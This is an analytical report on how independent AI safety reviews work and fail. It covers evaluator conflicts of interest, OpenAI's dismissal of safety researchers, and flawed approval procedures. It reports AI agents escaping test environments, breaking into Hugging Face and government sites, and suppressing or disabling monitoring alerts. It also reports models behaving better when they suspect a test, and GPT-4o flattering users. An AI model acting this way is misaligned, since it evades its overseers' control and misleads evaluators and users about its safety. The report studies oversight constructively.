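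Of OpenAI's four assessors, Transluce comes nearest to examining the procedure, because if OpenAI's alignment tests have gaps, reviewers will approve a model on incomplete evidence even if they follow every rule. Auditors would call this checking part of the procedure's design effectiveness. OpenAI says that its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the tasks it has announced checks the operating effectiveness of the Safety Advisory Group's reviews, for example by going through last year's decisions to find out whether the group saw every test result, what it recommended and whether the company's leadership accepted the advice.

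METR's agreement with Anthropic is the only one that seems broad enough for this kind of work. METR can assess the company's practices as well as its models, use much the same systems as the teams that assess risk, and talk to employees, who have permission to speak with it. It could pick one model, ask for the draft risk report and the internal criticism, and follow both to the decision. The last step may be difficult because METR can't see legally privileged material. If the company's lawyers took part in the discussion between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, METR might not learn what the two of them said, even if it saw everything they read.

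## What keeps outside reviewers independent and staff free to talk to them?

METR could still learn what Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer said to each other from someone who had been in the room. That person would need to believe it was safe to talk, and METR would need to be willing to publish something Anthropic might dislike, but access rights alone don't guarantee either condition.

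### How a reviewer becomes dependent

A company that chooses its own reviewer can pick one whose earlier reports were lenient. It may also pay the reviewer, who may then want the contract renewed. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, add that reviewers who once worked for AI companies may hold shares they can't yet sell, and that some may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. They cite research on financial auditing which found that such incentives bias findings in management's favour, and warn that this can happen without fraud.

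A reviewer who takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies because it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products for free. It also disclosed that it shared a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people working on the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with such staff.

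Because the developer controls access, it can also set the terms of a review. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before the model's release, but SecureBio got only four. Several evaluators have adopted a standard under which an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall. That was probably the best it could do, since refusing would have left it with no results. OpenAI also limited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack to the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months (The Indian Express, *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*).

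### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these incentives matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

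They divided 473 factories at random into two groups of nearly equal size. One group kept the old system. For the other, over two years, they changed several things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Separate technicians repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

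Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (specks of soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that the true figure was 59%. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from finding better people. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely factories' emissions vary) compared with the others. This modest average reduction came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

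The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together, so they couldn't cleanly separate the three effects. Repeat checks can strongly deter falsification even when they are rare. If technicians repeat one measurement in five, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked.

### What carries over to AI

The finding about auditors' honesty probably applies to AI reviewers in some form. Gujarat already certified its auditors, but they still misreported when the factory chose and paid them. Licensing AI evaluators without changing who selects them could have the same result. AI reviews could also easily adopt repeat checks, with a second team rerunning a random tenth of the first team's tests.

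Random assignment would be harder here than it was with the factories, where there were hundreds of sites, dozens of auditors and one standard set of measurements. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and most of them specialise. Drawing lots might send a biologist to examine how a company rewards its models in training, or send the same small team to two rivals in one year. But even without a lottery, having someone other than the developer choose the reviewer might provide much of the benefit. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by requiring its choice of reviewer for a risk report to have the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval.

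A pollution reading also has a right answer that another technician can check. It would be hard to pay METR for accuracy, because its judgement that a survey gave weak support to Anthropic's argument can't be checked in the same way. Honest reviewers may disagree about an argument, and a bonus for agreeing with a second team would encourage them to guess what that team would say.

The pollution result is the least likely to transfer to AI developers. Gujarat's factories had to accept an auditor and could face closure if the readings were bad enough, so honest reports gave them a reason to clean up. A frontier developer that receives an honest but damning report mostly faces embarrassment. Better incentives for reviewers might therefore make their reports more truthful without making the models much safer.

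The accounting firm Arthur Andersen shows what can happen when nobody changes the incentives. Its client Enron, an American energy company, paid it about $52 million in 2000, slightly more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen collapsed soon after. Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had good reason to protect its reputation instead. But Enron was an enormous client for the Houston partners who did the audit. To judge whether an evaluator is independent, outsiders should look at what the individuals on the team stand to gain, as well as at the organisation's accounts.

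### Who pays AI reviewers in 2026

METR relies on donations. It announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). The figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation and says it accepts no compensation for any of its risk assessments. According to NPR, it doesn't take money from AI companies' employees either.

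Because METR relies on donations, a developer can't cut its fee after a bad report, but Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that a less direct conflict of interest remains. He describes how billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with similar ties to the oil industry funded the evaluators. He also applies METR's own test for conflicts, which is whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details would trust the assessment materially less.

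Many people probably would have somewhat less. But the comparison is imperfect, because a factory in Gujarat paid for a particular report and could hire someone else if it disliked the result, while a donor who owns shares in an AI company has less influence over any one finding. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report is some evidence that METR will publish unwelcome conclusions. The bias could also run the other way, since many of these donors and researchers entered the field because they feared that AI might cause a catastrophe. A developer might reasonably worry that they are too quick to find danger.

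Evaluators with commercial income have more obvious conflicts. Anthropic is embedding staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards, and is paying for their work. It says it is paying because the work is urgent and there is no settled system for funding evaluators. NPR found that Accenture also has a deal with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's products in large businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. This is uncomfortably close to the arrangement at Andersen. An unfavourable finding about the safeguards could make the products harder to sell, which would cost Accenture money on the other deal.

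Goodfire, which is studying OpenAI's models during training, has ties to two developers. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell. If that is true, a consulting fee would presumably have little influence on Goodfire, but its investors may hope for another offer.

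Apollo Research has had philanthropic support, including a $2,178,700 grant described in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*. Apollo has since announced that it is becoming a public benefit corporation, which may make a profit but also commits to a public purpose. It says it told its funders beforehand that it might do this. It also offers a product called Watcher. If AI developers became important customers for Watcher, Apollo would have a second reason to keep them happy. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator that builds benchmarks, raised $40 million from investors in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year.

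### Paying from a common pot

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund that resembles the Gujarat scheme. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million in 2025. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no assessor would depend on the company it examined for its fee. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and assessors would have to rotate off a company after a set period.

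If five companies joined, the fund would have between $50 million and $250 million a year, enough to support several organisations of METR's size. One developer that disliked a report would have little leverage, but the fund could lose most of its money if most of the companies came to dislike its assessors and stopped paying. The proposal also gives the first organising role to the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. A compulsory levy would prevent companies from withdrawing their money, and Anthropic itself says that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

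Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that wants governments to license evaluators. He told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big developers for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff". A licence would give an evaluator something to lose, as long as the licensing body checked the evaluator's work and was prepared to revoke it. The experience in Gujarat suggests that the government should also control who assigns the evaluator.

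### Conflict rules and waiting periods

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. They want embedded evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also say frontier developers shouldn't own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds. Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business, but the letter has no legal force, and Anthropic had already announced its arrangement with Accenture.

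The 20-day guideline comes from the Forum's detailed standard, AEF-1. Evaluators that follow the standard answer questions about conflicts of interest, including whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor. The question covers only simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that someone could leave the developer on Friday, evaluate it on Monday and then return at a higher salary, and the evaluator could still truthfully answer no.

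Bak-Coleman gives two real examples. METR's May report on internal models at several companies, including OpenAI, credits a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention this. When METR assessed Anthropic in November, one evaluator was discussing a job there, yet METR answered no to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. Bak-Coleman knew about the job talks because METR disclosed them elsewhere in the same document, where someone reading only the checklist would have missed them.

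It's unclear which finding would have pleased a future employer. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That might alarm a safety researcher but please an investor, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Readers can't correct for a bias if they don't know its direction, which is a good reason to have firm rules about when reviewers can discuss jobs with the developer.

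Other fields have rules on conflicts of interest. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. American cardiology associations let experts with ties to a competing product discuss a guideline but not vote on the recommendations affected. After Enron, American law imposed a one-year cooling-off period on audit firms. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its chief executive or takes a senior financial post there, the audit firm can't audit that company until a year after that person last worked on the audit. This gives the firm a reason to discourage such moves.

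AI evaluators might struggle to follow a four-year rule. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and excluding everyone who had recently worked for a developer would remove many of the people who know where to look. The heart specialists' compromise would suit the field better. A former OpenAI engineer could explain how the company's monitoring works while colleagues without such ties wrote the conclusion. Evaluators could be stricter about future jobs than past ones, because someone negotiating a job has more to gain from a favourable report than someone who has left one. Anyone who starts job talks with the developer could leave the evaluation.

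### What only staff can tell a reviewer

An independent reviewer can still reach the wrong conclusion if the company's records are incomplete. Suppose the example panel's file shows four votes for approval, all dated before the launch. An employee might know that one panel member changed her vote after a call from the head of product, or that the sales team had already promised customers a release date. The employee might also know that their own team ran another test in April, disliked the result and left it out. An auditor might eventually find the test in the computing logs, but could learn about the call only from people who remember it.

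Such testimony can be wrong. The employee may have heard about the call second-hand or may dislike the head of product. Reviewers can use what she says to decide which records to request and whom to ask next, before deciding whether to believe it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. Testimony will matter in that study because the files will contain the results but may not show how much weight people gave them.

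Evaluators can ease developers' fear that such conversations will leak trade secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff. Anthropic let METR interview its researchers for the November assessment, then redacted much of the report, including what was driving the acceleration. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this made METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the causes would help others go faster too. Even so, letting staff speak and then redacting the report hinders a reviewer less than preventing the conversation.

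### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation.

OpenAI's stated reason is how the three handled sensitive information. In the statement Financial Express published, the company's research leaders said an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter. They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details of the breach, saying they generally keep employment matters private.

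Korbak and Balesni link their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person, without giving particulars, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the underlying reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him that he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

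Wang, by contrast, says she accidentally opened an executive's email that an IT error had made available to her, and reported it within minutes. Her account appears in Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by advocates for AI whistleblowers. If OpenAI was referring to the email incident, contact with evaluators explains at most two of the three dismissals.

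The two sides' accounts partly overlap. Korbak could have lost his job for communicating with METR, and OpenAI could sincerely believe that he mishandled sensitive information by doing so. They would then disagree about what he was allowed to share and whether the company had made this clear. His messages to METR and the company's policy at the time would help settle this, but neither side appears to have published them.

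Later events have answered only one of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. Six weeks later, it signed an agreement with METR and three other assessors. This counts somewhat against the idea that OpenAI wanted to get rid of outside evaluators. It doesn't show why the company dismissed the three, since a developer may want evaluators on its premises and still object to an employee who talks to them too freely. Apollo's agreement, with its list of approved staff, also requires the evaluators to send follow-up questions about confidential matters through the company. A company could adopt those rules because it had suffered a real leak or because it wanted to hear every conversation.

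### What fear does to the evidence

The dismissals can weaken future reviews whichever side is right, because other employees have to guess what would get them into trouble. Balesni wrote in a post quoted by CNBC that former colleagues worried about searches of their personal phones for messages to him and to third parties. His account is second-hand and comes from one side, but the worry would be natural in anyone who saw three colleagues leave and didn't learn exactly what they had done.

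Suppose five employees know that an executive informally overruled the panel, and each has a 30% chance of mentioning it to a reviewer. If they decide independently, there is an 83% chance that the reviewer hears about it from at least one of them. If fear cuts each employee's chance of mentioning it to 5%, the reviewer's chance of hearing about it falls to 23%. A reviewer who interviews all five and hears nothing therefore has some evidence that the panel wasn't overruled if each would speak up with a probability of 30%, but very little if that probability is 5%.

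OpenAI had faced similar complaints before. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* recounts that in 2024 the company reportedly dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned, said he had given up his equity so that he could criticise the company. After a public outcry, OpenAI soon released former employees from restrictions on criticising it. Transformer also cites a *Washington Post* report that employees had no confidential way to give information to the outside investigators who examined Sam Altman's conduct as chief executive.

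A developer could reduce this fear without giving up its secrets. It could tell employees in writing what they may share with each evaluator, so nobody has to guess. Evaluators could also choose interviewees at random. If Apollo drew 30 names from the 200 people who had worked on a model and spoke to each alone, OpenAI would know whom Apollo had interviewed but not who had mentioned the abandoned test. This would work only if OpenAI couldn't read the interview notes. That is a problem for Apollo's pilot if OpenAI can see the records it requires of formal conversations.

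The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want evaluators to be safe from retaliation and able to talk candidly with staff one on one, but none of their five conditions protects those staff. Beyond whatever protection the law gives employees, a developer could promise that someone outside management will read the evidence before it dismisses anyone who has recently spoken to an evaluator. OpenAI could still arrange a similar review of the three dismissals by letting a person both sides accept read the investigation file and announce only whether it supports the stated reason.

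## How do review procedures fail?

Independent reviewers and candid employees can expose a failed safety review, but they need to know what to look for. People may bypass the procedure or misdescribe it to the directors who oversee it. They may carry out every step after the steps have stopped serving their purpose. The company may change a rule once it becomes hard to follow, or the reviewers may reason carefully from bad evidence. A check that catches one of these failures can easily miss the others. For instance, an auditor who finds five signed verdicts in a file still doesn't know whether the test results in it are valid evidence of safety.

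### What OpenAI's board heard about safety reviews

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's controlling non-profit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within a week. On a podcast the following May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied (Fortune, 2024). The directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. According to PYMNTS, Toner also said that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes.

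OpenAI had an internal safety board, separate from its board of directors, that was supposed to review models before release. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book extract in the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

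Former insiders testified about some of this in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, a former employee, described the Indian deployment. She didn't think the model had posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to get used to following its safety process before the technology became more powerful. Tasha McCauley, another former director, said the board had not been at all confident that it was getting the information it needed to make decisions. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and that he was not telling the truth.

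Bret Taylor, who by then chaired the board, replied to Toner for OpenAI in 2024. He said the company was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues. He also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had concluded that the old board did not act out of concern about product safety or security. OpenAI's published summary of that review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust between him and the board.

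The reply doesn't really answer Toner's point. Directors may dismiss a chief executive because they no longer trust him, and their distrust may come partly from what he told them about safety approvals. WilmerHale's conclusion about the board's motives doesn't establish whether those statements were accurate.

Some witnesses have competing interests. Murati now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, and Musk has his own. But Murati risked a perjury charge if she lied, and she had wanted Altman to stay, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and that the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had improperly abandoned its charitable goals, so the verdict isn't a finding about what Altman told the directors.

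If Toner is right, the directors' mistake was to learn about safety approvals from the executive whose launches the approval process could delay. If the safety board had sent them its own numbered decisions, they would have seen only one approval, not the three they had heard about. The Indian test needed a different check because Microsoft ran it, so it might not have appeared in OpenAI's own deployment logs. Someone would have had to compare the approvals with a list of every place where partners were using OpenAI's models.

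The non-profit board's Safety and Security Committee can now delay a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the same trial that it had formally requested two delays, that its requests for information had caused others, and that it had met no resistance. His testimony appears in a September report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that regards OpenAI's 2025 restructuring as a major loss for the public. The campaign found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time directors, has its own staff. It also could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments before the attack on Hugging Face. The committee may therefore have enough power to stop a dangerous model but not learn of the danger in time.

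### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Whereas Toner had complained about what the directors heard, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements to the public about the safety of its model development. It also alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring.

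The complaint makes two legal claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, one that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta's office argues that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

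According to the complaint, OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI itself gave the attorney general that figure, and IBTimes UK warns against reading it as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A company that looked less carefully for such incidents, or counted them less strictly, might have reported fewer.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. In a statement quoted in the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. His point about other developers has some support, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other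 organisations' systems. But it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public, which depends on whether the company's statements about its own safeguards were accurate.

No court has ruled on either claim, so the reasonably secure facts come mostly from OpenAI's disclosures. The company accepts that its models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Drawing on what OpenAI has published, Not For Private Gain adds that staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The monitors that read the models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations involved. These facts make the attack look preventable, but they don't prove that OpenAI knew it was endangering the public or lied about it.

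California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, such as by counting each misleading statement. The other remedies are probably a greater threat to OpenAI, since they include a court order to change its practices and the surrender of any profits the court attributes to those practices.

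An auditor could have exposed the gap in monitoring before July by looking for a monitoring record for every evaluation in the scheduling log.

### Following a procedure that has lost its purpose

A review can also fail when everyone involved is honest and follows the rules. *Institutionalized Organizations*, a 1977 article by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, explains why organisations keep formal structures that have little to do with their work. Outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have certain departments, job titles and procedures, and they give money and legitimacy to those that do. When a procedure gets in the way of the work, managers often keep the procedure and let the work carry on separately, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. American schools, for instance, checked carefully that teachers held the right certificates but seldom inspected their lessons.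 People assumed their colleagues were acting in good faith, so they didn't look closely.

A dozen AI developers now have safety frameworks. Meyer and Rowan's argument implies that such documents would spread whether or not they made anyone safer, because governments and business customers have come to expect them.

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power argued that auditors often can't judge the underlying work, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it. They might inspect a hospital's quality procedures instead of its surgery. The organisation then adapts to produce the evidence auditors want. It may set up an office to satisfy them while everyone else carries on as before, or staff may shift their effort to whatever leaves a good record. Either way, a clean audit reassures people without showing that the work has improved, and when it fails to prevent a scandal,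 people usually demand more auditing.

Power wrote mainly about Britain and was interpreting how auditing spread, so we can't tell from his argument how often audits become rituals. Audits can avoid this. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported far more honestly after researchers changed who chose and paid them, and the factories that polluted most reduced their pollution.

In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished policies that nobody carries out from policies that people carry out faithfully but that do little to achieve their goals. An auditor who samples files can catch only the first kind.

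The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented recent example of a certificate that gave less assurance of safety than it appeared to. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), certified the aircraft in 2017. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who acted on its behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. This was legal and had been common practice in some form for decades.

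In both crashes, faulty readings from a single sensor triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted activation. Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator, but without reproducing the sensor failure and the confusing alarms it would cause. A panel of international regulators found that no document submitted to the FAA had evaluated MCAS as a complete system, and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS.

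A congressional committee's 2020 report described the pressure on Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure. The committee also concluded that the aircraft had complied with the FAA's rules, and it took the crashes of a compliant aircraft as evidence that the certification system was flawed.

Boeing's failure involved deception as well as a procedure that had lost its purpose. In 2021 the company admitted to the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. But the simulator tests would have been unrealistic even if both pilots had been completely honest.

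Two checks might have caught the problem. The fourfold increase could have triggered a new assessment by someone who could see the whole system, and Boeing could have tested ordinary pilots in a simulator with a failed sensor and every alarm sounding. An AI developer can use similar checks. It can have an approval expire when a model gets new tools or more autonomy. If its safety argument assumes that staff will stop a misbehaving agent within minutes, it can test this by staging a false alarm at 3 a.m. and timing their response.

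### Rewriting a rule when it starts to bind

In its first safety framework, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and committed to delay only under narrower conditions, which depended partly on whether it was ahead of its competitors. It also published separate lists of what it would do alone and what it thought the whole industry should do, and added a public roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports.

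Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made a rule that relied on clear results hard to apply. Governments had done less than it hoped. Some safeguards the old policy would eventually have required, such as security against the most capable state attackers, were probably beyond any single company. And if only the careful developers stopped, they would lose their influence and the careless ones would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone.

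An obvious objection to the change is that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are racing ahead. Anthropic was already known to have competitors in 2023, and the original policy allowed loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's pursuit of the technology. Ordinary competition is a much weaker excuse. The change also came in the same month that Anthropic admitted it was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for automated research. Chris Painter of METR, who reviewed a draft, warned in the same *Time* article that without firm thresholds, danger might build up gradually and never reach a point that sets off an alarm.

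Anthropic's last reason is serious, and the company may be right about the effect of stopping while other developers continue. But it could have made the same argument before giving the pledge. Outsiders should expect any developer, including Anthropic, to keep a burdensome promise only while it still thinks the promise is wise.

Anthropic at least made the change openly. It could have kept the pledge and quietly lowered its standard for an adequate safeguard, which would have drawn less criticism but left outsiders worse off. In November it delayed a training run as a precaution. This shows that the company can hold back without a rule, though nobody could have predicted the delay from the February policy.

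OpenAI, by contrast, hadn't written the rules it needed. Its Preparedness Framework includes little about how to protect a model that reaches the Critical level, because OpenAI intended to update the document before any model got there. Astra reached that level in September 2026, before the update was made. Not For Private Gain criticizes the company for improvising safeguards that it should have settled in advance. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework, and had slowed some of its training in the meantime. Safeguards designed for Astra may even be better than anything the company could have written in April 2025. But an auditor had no earlier standard for judging whether they were sufficient.

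Readers who compare published versions of the rules can catch a change like Anthropic's only after it has been made. To let them object sooner, a developer could announce a few months ahead that it plans to loosen a rule, and apply the old rule to models already in training. It could also give someone with no stake in the launch a veto over changes that weaken the rules. At Anthropic, the obvious candidate is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board currently only has to consult.

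### Careful reviews of bad evidence

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it three days later and published an account of its mistake. The update had done well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial had liked it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery, and it released the update because the test and trial results were good.

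Nobody had skipped or misreported the review. The reviewers had measured the wrong things, and the procedure gave those measurements more weight than the testers' unease. OpenAI said afterwards that it had made the wrong decision, and that concerns about a model's behaviour would in future be able to block a launch even when the measurements looked good. OpenAI already had a check that could have caught the failure, but had not taken it seriously enough.

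A more difficult problem arises if the model knows it is being tested. Suppose a model would misbehave in 2% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those. In 1,000 tests, the reviewers would expect about two failures instead of 20. Running another 10,000 tests would make their estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the true rate.

In 2025, models could already tell tests from ordinary use fairly well. Joe Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts of both and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test higher 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. In Apollo Research's later tests, GPT-5.5 often wrote that it suspected a test, so the testers at least knew to be careful, but a model that suspects a test without writing it down is harder to deal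 with.

Reviewers have some ways around the problem of models behaving better when they suspect a test. They can replay real tasks from the company's own staff instead of inventing scenarios, and after a release they can compare the model's behaviour in use with what the tests predicted. They can also interfere with the model directly. Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the idea of being in a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. If a model behaves worse when it stops suspecting a test, its original score was too favourable.

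### Can a review process rely on AI reviewers?

Developers increasingly use AI systems to produce and assess the evidence for safety reviews, because there is too much of it for people to read. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results, sometimes under time pressure. The company noted that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure it, but did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6.

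The 2026 evidence on how well AI reviewers perform is mixed. Hossain and colleagues tested strong AI judges and found them much less accurate on safety questions than on another set of questions. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack doubted their own AI agents' judgement. According to the California complaint, as described by Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later, the company published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

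These results don't rule out relying on AI reviewers. Relying on a reviewer requires some way of knowing how often it is wrong, but doesn't require it to have goodwill, and an AI reviewer's error rate is easier to measure than a safety panel's. A developer can give an AI reviewer a thousand old files with planted flaws and count how many it finds, which no human panel would tolerate. The developer can also keep using the exact version it tested, whereas human reviewers get tired or resign. Hawley compared an organisation's statement to a reading from a pressure gauge. Bennett disputed that comparison for companies, but it fits an AI reviewer quite well. The people who chose the AI reviewer and decided how far to trust it remain responsible for its mistakes.

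People can also check an AI reviewer without repeating all its work. Suppose it clears 10,000 transcripts as harmless and 50 of them contain something serious. A person who reads 200 randomly chosen cleared transcripts has a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 50, and reading 600 raises the chance to about 95%. This would take a few weeks and put an upper limit on how many serious transcripts the AI reviewer was likely to have missed.

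The method has two weak points. First, the person has to be able to recognise the problem on reading it, and they may not recognise subtle sabotage in thousands of lines of code. Second, the planted flaws have to resemble real ones. If an AI reviewer can tell when a file has been planted, its score on those files will overstate its real performance, just as a model may behave better in a test than in use.

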